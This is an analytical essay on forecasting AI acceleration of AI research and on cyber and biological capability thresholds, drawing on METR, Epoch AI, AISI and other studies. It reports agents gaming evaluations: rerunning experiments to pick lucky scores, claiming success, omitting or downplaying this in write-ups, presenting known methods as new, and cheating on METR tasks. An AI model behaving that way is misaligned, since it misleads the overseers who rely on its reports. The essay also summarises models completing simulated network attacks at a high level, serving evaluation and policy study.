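Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. Anthropic reports, for example, that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

Kwa uses this count to estimate labour uplift. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that code and other work contribute equally in a Cobb-Douglas formula. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

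The result hardly depends on how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other. If substitution is hard, researchers with fast coding tools should spend less time coding and more on the work that limits their progress, so they would need an enormous coding speedup to produce eight times as much code. If it is easy, they should spend more time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. The table applies Kwa's model to three values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work.

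| σ | Coding speedup needed | Share of time spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

Anthropic could help test the model by reporting what share of their time its researchers now spend coding. But the conclusion about uplift depends more on whether today's code is as valuable as the old code.

In an early-2025 trial by METR, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines of code when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. If AI has made Anthropic's code 1.8 times as long for the same purpose, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the uplift is 2.1. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI might make code 1.5 times as long and that about half of the code might have very little value. The real increase would then be about 2.7-fold and the uplift 1.6.

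Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the increase. In late 2025, AI already wrote most of the code, and code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters, though the newer models don't seem to write much longer code. This is a good answer to the objection about length, but it doesn't show how valuable the extra code is. Readers pointed out that much of it may be for products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and that staff have an incentive to produce more code when their employer publicises the total.

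After allowing for these problems, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. He suggests that Anthropic could measure the length problem directly. One reader proposed having AI delete every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code, then comparing how much is left.

Kwa takes an exponent of 0.55 for labour from Greenblatt, so even with an uplift of 2.8, research would progress only about 1.8 times as fast if compute stayed the same. His estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace. Code review could reduce the gain further, because the time people need for it has become the main constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

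### Real tasks and benchmark tasks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that AI agents perform much worse on work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. By his account, estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, and the estimate in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

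Naam accepts that some gap was predictable. METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, but someone who already knows the project may need as little as a tenth of that time. Adjusting for this could reduce OpenAI's 33-fold gap to about threefold. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can mark, which tend to be tidier than real work.

More importantly, he claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But the trend depends heavily on which success rate is used. The following estimates come from fitting an S-shaped curve to OpenAI's two published rates for each month, treating the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

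| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 18 months |

The 80% figures are especially rough because they concern tasks much shorter than those in the data, and changes in delegation may affect all four horizons. Still, Naam could be right that reliability is improving slowly, even if agents are getting better at long tasks almost as fast as forecasters assumed (Kokotajlo and Lifland used doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months for METR's horizon).

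Unreliable agents can still be very useful to a researcher who can spot a failure and try again. Anthropic's staff say AI helps mostly by assisting them, so Naam's figures don't contradict METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up. But Naam's evidence is a strong objection to forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as the length of project an agent can handle alone.

The difference matters for OpenAI's 2028 target. If both trends continued until March 2028, its agents would complete half of all three-day tasks without help, but their success rate would reach 80% only on tasks of about half an hour. An automated researcher that failed at one in five half-hour tasks would still need people to check its work closely, even if it sometimes finished a project that would take a person several days.

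## Experimental tests of AI's ability to do research

OpenAI's success rates depend on which tasks its researchers choose to give to AI. An experimenter can avoid this problem by setting the tasks in advance, along with the time and computing power each system gets. The result shows what AI can do under those conditions, but not how much a laboratory gains from using it.

### Research tasks with a score

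*RE-Bench* (2024), the research-engineering benchmark in METR and FRI's survey, includes problems such as making a program run faster on an AI chip and predicting the best settings for a training run too large to carry out. A program scores every solution, so the benchmark can compare experts and AI agents given the same problem and the same amount of time. In 2024 the best agents found quick improvements and scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts gained more from extra time. They were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours in total.

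METR added these problems to the tasks it uses to estimate models' time horizons, a set that has since run short of hard tasks. METR added longer ones in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026) already described the expanded set as "nearly saturated". Once a model completes almost all the tasks, its estimated time horizon depends on a few of the longest ones.

Cheating can make those few results unusable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, which left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The estimated horizon was 71 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, too wide to show whether the model had reached a 40-hour horizon. The interval covers almost ten doublings, or more than three years of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

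METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This evidence was enough for a model well short of the threshold, but it would be weak for a model close to the threshold.

Before 2025, most researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* predicted that AI able to solve the existing engineering tests would significantly speed up AI research. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled suggests they may have been right. But a near-perfect score on these tests doesn't show whether a laboratory has sped up by 1.3 times or 3 times.

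Contests without a maximum score stay useful for longer. In one, entrants try to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made minor changes to an existing program, such as cutting its training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, while Claude Fable 5 introduced newer ideas. Training time alone would not show this difference, so someone has to read the solutions to learn whether AI invented anything.

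### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI designed InnovationEval to test invention directly. In October 2026, Owen and Bye reported its early results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They compared AI agents' work with a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is an hour on one AI chip) and no internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one, the baseline. The method didn't have to resemble SDPO, because Epoch AI compared the size of the improvement:

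share of SDPO's gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent's method that scored 51.5 would achieve 15% of the gain.

Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and a slow method can look better because it uses more computing time. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and excluded improvements outside the task, Sol's figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

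Both agents nevertheless reported success. They had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results, which makes a useless method look good. If such a method's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. In the example above, the method would appear to achieve 15% of SDPO's gain through this selection alone. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own. Both also presented existing ideas as largely new.

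Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a judge can't accept an agent's own account of its research, and checking the results takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Knowing about SDPO helped less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. The agents therefore had trouble both finding good ideas and carrying them out. These extra runs also show that a paper is useful for comparison only for a short time, since later models may already know the answer.

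Failure to match a single paper is good evidence against very reliable automated research, because an agent that could match nearly any recent paper would rarely fail on this one. It is much weaker evidence against partial success, because an agent that could match a third of recent papers would still fail on a randomly chosen one two times out of three. SDPO may also be a harsh standard. Published methods are the successes left after many other projects failed, and plenty of competent researchers might not match SDPO with 3,000 GPU-hours. Giving human researchers the same task and budget would show how harsh the standard is.

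Epoch AI plans to repeat and expand the test. With more papers, the test could settle a forecast fairly cleanly. For example, the question could be whether an agent matches the gains of at least five out of ten papers that Epoch AI selects in advance, all published after the agent's training data ends. A positive result would show when agents gained an ability, but not how much faster AI was improving.

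### Open questions, judged by the people who had answered them

InnovationEval's agents knew which scores to improve, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions without any score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the tabular data a model receives have changed in character.

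Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs, and separate credits for experiments. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, except that the experimenters fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Each paper's original authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent's two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

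The main problem was poor judgement about what to investigate. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six ideas and rejected them all within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had looked for could not exist. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts and identified many of the flaws that the human reviewers later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

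The software running the agents doesn't seem to explain these failures. When Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It budgeted badly in a different way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, as they acknowledge. But the scores were so low that these biases are unlikely to have changed the verdicts. The small sample is a more serious limitation, because two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail.

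Getting an AI-written paper through blind conference review would be a poor milestone. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each AI-written paper had an independent 10% chance of acceptance, there would be an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) that at least one of 20 got in. A better milestone would require a minimum acceptance rate for papers on many research questions, judged by experts who don't know which papers AI wrote.

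### A research task on which agents succeeded

Opus 4.8 did far better in an Anthropic experiment published in August as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Its task was to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and receive a score. It could then build on its own results and those of the other agents.

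Chen and colleagues measured what fraction of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour the method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks. The score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root. If a method closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average would be 27%, but the geometric mean would be zero. Agents therefore had to make progress on every benchmark. They also had to avoid significantly reducing the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

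The top-scoring method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. However, the methods reduced the problems without eliminating them. In two of the runs on sycophancy, for example, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. On all seven problems for which people had proposed ideas, the agents beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The result shows that a team of agents with rapid feedback can beat a person's first proposal, but it is weak evidence of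 how the agents would compare with a researcher who could also run experiments.

Frequent scores help explain why Opus 4.8 succeeded here and failed on the NeurIPS questions, where it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer. But InnovationEval also had a measurable goal, so frequent scores can't be the whole explanation. The agents also had different baselines to beat. Anthropic's agents only had to improve on the original behavior of small, publicly available models, and they could adapt known methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same general approach, which built on published work. InnovationEval required a new idea that improved on an already strong method.

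Some of Anthropic's agents cheated in the same way as those in InnovationEval. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. They excluded these attempts, and the hidden benchmark gave them a further check. Research without a reliable test lacks this protection, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice.

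A smaller study came closer to having an AI improve its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose among more than 50 attempts, so 65% is probably somewhat too high.

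These results would settle whether AI can improve a model's behaviour on specified tests. How much they imply about the pace of AI research depends on how much of that research can be scored quickly and reliably. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended, and this is the main uncertainty in applying either experiment's results to a real laboratory.

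### Randomised trials of developers

A randomised trial can measure how much AI helps people, even if the AI can't finish their projects alone. In METR's early-2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could use AI, so that a difference in average completion time would be due to AI and not to the choice of tasks.

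The developers took 19% longer with AI. Beforehand, they expected it to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had reduced it by 20%. A job that took four hours without AI would have taken almost 4.8 hours with it, but the developers would have guessed 3.2. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

The finding of a slowdown is now out of date. METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported raw estimates in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR believes the true speedup was larger, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to make much faster.

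A trial can fail to show a large benefit if developers withhold tasks they don't want to risk doing without AI. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for five of her ten tasks and makes no difference to the others. If she withholds the five that AI speeds up, the trial will show no speedup.

Agents also made it harder to measure the time spent on a task. Suppose a developer used to do two tasks one after the other, spending two hours on each. She now supervises agents on both at once and finishes both in three hours. Each task takes an hour longer, but the total time falls from four hours to three. METR therefore decided to change the design and look for other measures.

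One alternative is to analyse records of what people ask agents to do. A METR study by Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR technical staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on the productivity gain. Transcripts are better suited to an upper limit than to a central estimate because people tend to give agents the tasks where agents help most, including some that nobody would otherwise have done.

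A well-run randomised trial could resolve a question about labour uplift on a specified set of tasks, but not, by itself, one about overall progress, which also depends on compute and on whether the extra work is useful. The 2025 trial is a reason to distrust the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. If they overestimated by the same factor of 1.5, their true gain would be eightfold, which under the formulas used earlier would still make overall progress about 1.9 times as fast. Their error could be much larger, since they were judging different work with different tools.

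### Failed projects and faster progress

The agents' failures in these experiments, like Naam's figures, are compatible with METR's finding of a doubling at Anthropic. A researcher who chose the experiments herself could gain a great deal from agents that did all the engineering.

Newer models have not obviously removed the need for such a person. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported tests of six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on its capabilities index. OpenAI's agents also complete fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The internal models that METR examined at Anthropic may be better, but outsiders can't run these tests on them.

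Two of the researchers behind the NeurIPS experiment are more sceptical in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology. They expect rapid gains on measurable goals, such as making AI systems more efficient, but doubt that these will lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress. The distinction is useful, but efficiency is a large part of effective compute, so AI could substantially speed up progress by that measure while remaining poor at open-ended research. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether the acceleration could continue without better judgement about what to study.

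*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. A laboratory could produce better evidence by randomly assigning whole projects to teams with or without the newest agents for several months and giving each team the same compute. Judges who didn't know which teams had the agents could then compare how much the results improved the laboratory's models. Because whole projects would be assigned, researchers couldn't withhold particular tasks, and it wouldn't matter how many agents they ran at once. However, some teams would have to work for months without the laboratory's best tools, which a company in a close race might refuse to allow.

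## Cyber and biological capabilities as targets

A hospital's head of computer security wants to know when AI will be able to break into networks like hers, and has little use for a forecast of how fast AI research will go. AI could gain that ability before it has taken over anybody's job, because an attack needs only one group with access to one capable model, while automating an occupation means putting AI to work in thousands of workplaces.

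She can also use the date to decide when to start on particular defences. Suppose she needs 18 months to replace old machines that no longer get security updates, and attackers can download a capable model six months after a leading company builds one. She then has to start a year before the company builds it. Someone preparing for biological threats can do the same calculation with the time it takes to make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders.

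### RAND's five problems

Defence planners have wider worries, and Mitre (2025) described five of them to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*. His testimony draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd at RAND, a policy research organisation. The last column of the table adds what a forecaster could try to date in each case.

| Problem | What might happen | What a forecaster could date |
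|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A country gains a decisive advantage, such as a cyber strike that disables the enemy's means of striking back | An ability, probably a secret one |
| Systemic shifts | Armed forces adopt AI at scale and the balance of power changes | Adoption |
| Empowered non-experts | AI guides people without expertise through making dangerous weapons | An ability, measured by what people do with it |
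| Artificial entities | AI acts independently, beyond human control | An ability and a tendency to use it |
| Instability | Countries racing to build AGI come closer to war | What rivals believe about each other |

Mitre presents all five as problems of AGI, but a model could be very good at finding software flaws or coaching a novice in a laboratory without matching people at most other work. This is the main reason to forecast those abilities separately.

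Capability targets work less well for predicting systemic shifts. Mitre points out that in military history, adopting a new technology has mattered more than being the first to discover it, so a laboratory result could come years before the shift. Instability could also come before the capability exists, because a country might act on a mistaken belief that its rival was about to gain a decisive weapon.

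Mitre also asks what the US government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1% of people. This target is more specific than AGI, but it doesn't specify how well the programmers could attack or defend a network. Testers have tried to measure that ability directly.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

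The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests advanced models before their release, has tracked their cyber abilities since 2023. Many of its tests are short exercises in which the model must exploit one weakness to find hidden data. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, succeeded at 73% of them.

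An intruder in a real network has to combine many such skills, so AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 would have met a target of "half the steps on average", although it never took over the network.

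A fairly small improvement at each step can greatly increase the completion rate. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 96.3% chance of succeeding at each one would complete the whole attack 30% of the time, and a model with a 98.4% chance would complete it 60% of the time.

Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* covers AISI's first result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was 2 successes in 10, and AISI later reported 3 in 10. If a forecast had required a 30% success rate, that one extra success would have changed whether it came true. Even a model with a true rate of exactly 30% would get fewer than 3 successes in 10 about 38% of the time.

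Reliability matters more when someone is defending the network. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If half of the failed attempts alert a security team that shuts the attacker out for good, the chance of ever succeeding falls to 46%, however many attempts the attacker had planned. The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but wasn't sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

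### Doubling times that soon went out of date

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software. In December 2025, the British government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from DSIT, said that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's internal estimate as of February 2026 as 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

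AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% success rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings.

- With a doubling time of eight months, that takes about 39 months, until late 2028 or early 2029.
- With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it takes about 23 months, until August 2027.

About eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had succeeded on every attempt at all six AISI tasks of eight hours or more. Six tasks are too few to establish a time horizon, and AISI had timed few people on them. But someone who had used either trend to decide when to prepare would probably have started too late.

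Results also depend on the computing budget. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) to compare old and new models. Without this limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. In its simulated networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that point. Forecasters who don't specify a budget could therefore get widely different dates from the same model.

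AISI was unsure whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The earlier estimate had been fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, but the two new models still departed from it.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's safety policy sets High and Critical thresholds for cyber capabilities, as it does for research automation. Under its April 2025 wording, a model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations. It can do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of security flaws that matter in practice.

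There are also two ways for a model to qualify as Critical. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a novel attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber on 5 February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, and described the decision as a precaution. Such a decision may be a poor guide to measured performance. In AISI's comparison of models on The Last Ones, which included GPT-5.3-Codex, only Mythos Preview averaged more than 16 of the 32 steps. GPT-5.3-Codex might still have reached High by finding flaws, but the designation date is when OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability.

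On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level, seven months after it classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The earlier classification was precautionary, so the gap doesn't establish how long AI took to get from High to Critical. If GPT-5.3-Codex fell short of High and AI only crossed that threshold in May, the interval was less than four months.

A planner may still prefer precautionary dates, because an early warning does less harm than a late one, but she shouldn't use them to estimate how fast AI is improving.

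### A protected network with no planted weakness

The strongest outside evidence about Critical came three months after OpenAI's decision. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a new simulated network that AISI designed with much better protection and no deliberate way in. AISI worked on it with a security company for five months, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

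| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Even the people who built the test underestimated how soon a model would solve it. GPT-6 Astra had come out in September, so the ability probably existed at least two months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and three months before the public heard about it. A question about cyber ability should specify which of those dates counts.

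Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a true success rate of at least about 74% on this network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results fit the novel-attack route to that rating fairly well. AISI gave the models only an objective, and they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. The results provide much less evidence about the route that requires finding flaws in many real critical systems.

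The test was also easier than AISI intended. A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details, which AISI described as starting from "a position of assumed compromise" (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). So the runs don't show that the models could have broken in from outside. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small, had no real users and lacked the cloud services most organisations rely on. It had automatic protection but no security team, and AISI had to switch off some of the usual Windows defences.

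Other conditions made the test harder for the models. Nobody guided them, and AISI says that better software around the models or a larger budget could improve the results. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description for networks like this one, but the models might do worse against a company whose staff were watching for them.

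### From one success to real harm

These results put several possible cyber targets in order. Each one leaves out something that the next requires.

| Target | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One complete attack on an undefended simulated network | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Success in at least half of ten attempts on that network | A newer version of Mythos Preview, with 6 of 10 |
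| Success in every run on a well-protected network without a security team | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Reliable success against a capable security team | No public result |
| Serious damage to essential services | Depends on attackers and defenders as well as on AI |

The newer version of Mythos Preview, from later in the model's development, also completed AISI's other early network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed on it. A forecasting question about "Mythos Preview" could therefore have two different answers if it doesn't name a version.

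The NCSC has forecast an event similar to the one in the last row. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the NCSC, in its annual report in November, called a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure using AI-powered malware "highly likely" by 2028. In British intelligence assessments, that phrase usually means a probability of about 80–90%. This target is much closer than a score on a simulated network to what a hospital or power company fears.

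But whether an attack happens could have little to do with progress in AI. A criminal group might use an ordinary model against a badly maintained network, or a country with a far better model might choose not to attack. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne attributes the expected rise in incidents to old weaknesses that attackers can now find on a much larger scale. "AI-powered" also needs a definition, because it could cover both malware that makes its own decisions and malware whose author asked a chatbot to fix a bug.

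A capability forecast and a harm forecast can therefore both be right while giving very different dates. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the Zero Energy result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. According to Help Net Security, he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports his view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. The test had no security team, but it may still underestimate the danger to badly protected organisations.

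### Biological uplift as a randomised comparison

Tests on a simulated network can show what AI does alone, but the main worry about biological weapons has been that AI could help a person who lacks the skills to make one. Testers call this help "uplift", and the clearest way to measure it is a randomised comparison. They recruit people with little laboratory experience and randomly let some use AI, while the others have only ordinary resources such as the internet. Both groups try the same harmless tasks, which require similar skills to the dangerous ones, and the testers compare their success rates.

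This differs from testing a model's knowledge. A model may answer expert-level exam questions correctly, but a novice using it still has to ask the right questions, recognise mistakes and do the work by hand. The government's December 2025 press release said that AI was outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously couldn't do. To estimate uplift, a forecaster would need the success rate of similar people without AI, which the press release doesn't give.

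In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone for a series of laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

The trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish the whole sequence, but it was so small that it could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if AI had doubled the chance of success, from 6.6% to about 13%, the trial might still have produced these numbers. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a doubling.

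The individual tasks are more informative because more people completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. This estimate suggests a modest benefit from mid-2025 models but doesn't rule out a slight disadvantage or a large gain.

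The result is also dated, because the models in the trial came out before Mythos Preview and both versions of Astra, and there seems to be no comparable public trial with 2026 models. The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 chatbots let large numbers of novices do advanced biology, but it is a poor guide to what today's models can do.

Even a perfect trial would not directly measure the danger of a real attack. Participants work in an equipped laboratory with materials that someone else has bought legally. A terrorist would have to obtain the materials without attracting attention, but might have more time and stronger motivation than a volunteer. A target such as "AI doubles novices' success on these tasks" is clear enough to test, but someone would still have to judge how far the result applies to an attack.

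### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic's safety policy sets two thresholds for AI capabilities related to chemical and biological weapons. The first, for non-novel weapons, covers AI that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The second, for novel weapons, covers AI that could help more expert groups make something far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

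A trial with novices mainly provides evidence about the non-novel threshold. Testing the novel threshold would mean comparing teams of experts with and without AI. That is harder to arrange, because there are fewer experts and testing whether they could design a novel weapon might itself be dangerous. A company therefore has to rely more on expert opinion and on performance at harmless research.

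In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the lower of its biological thresholds at the time. Like OpenAI's decision about GPT-5.3-Codex, this was a precaution. Hong and colleagues' trial, which used models of about the same age, gives forecasters a reason to doubt that the decision marks the date when AI could help a novice make a biological weapon.

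In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Both judgements can be correct if the model speeds up experts' work without enabling a weapon of an entirely new scale. But careful reviewers might place the boundary differently, depending on what they take "significantly" to mean and how much worse than COVID-19 they think the weapon would have to be.

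### A capability forecast that was years too late

In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk that AI would contribute to a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems.

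Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio, which created the test, and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already reached it. Their forecasts were at least five years too late, even though the event was precisely defined and a test for it was available.

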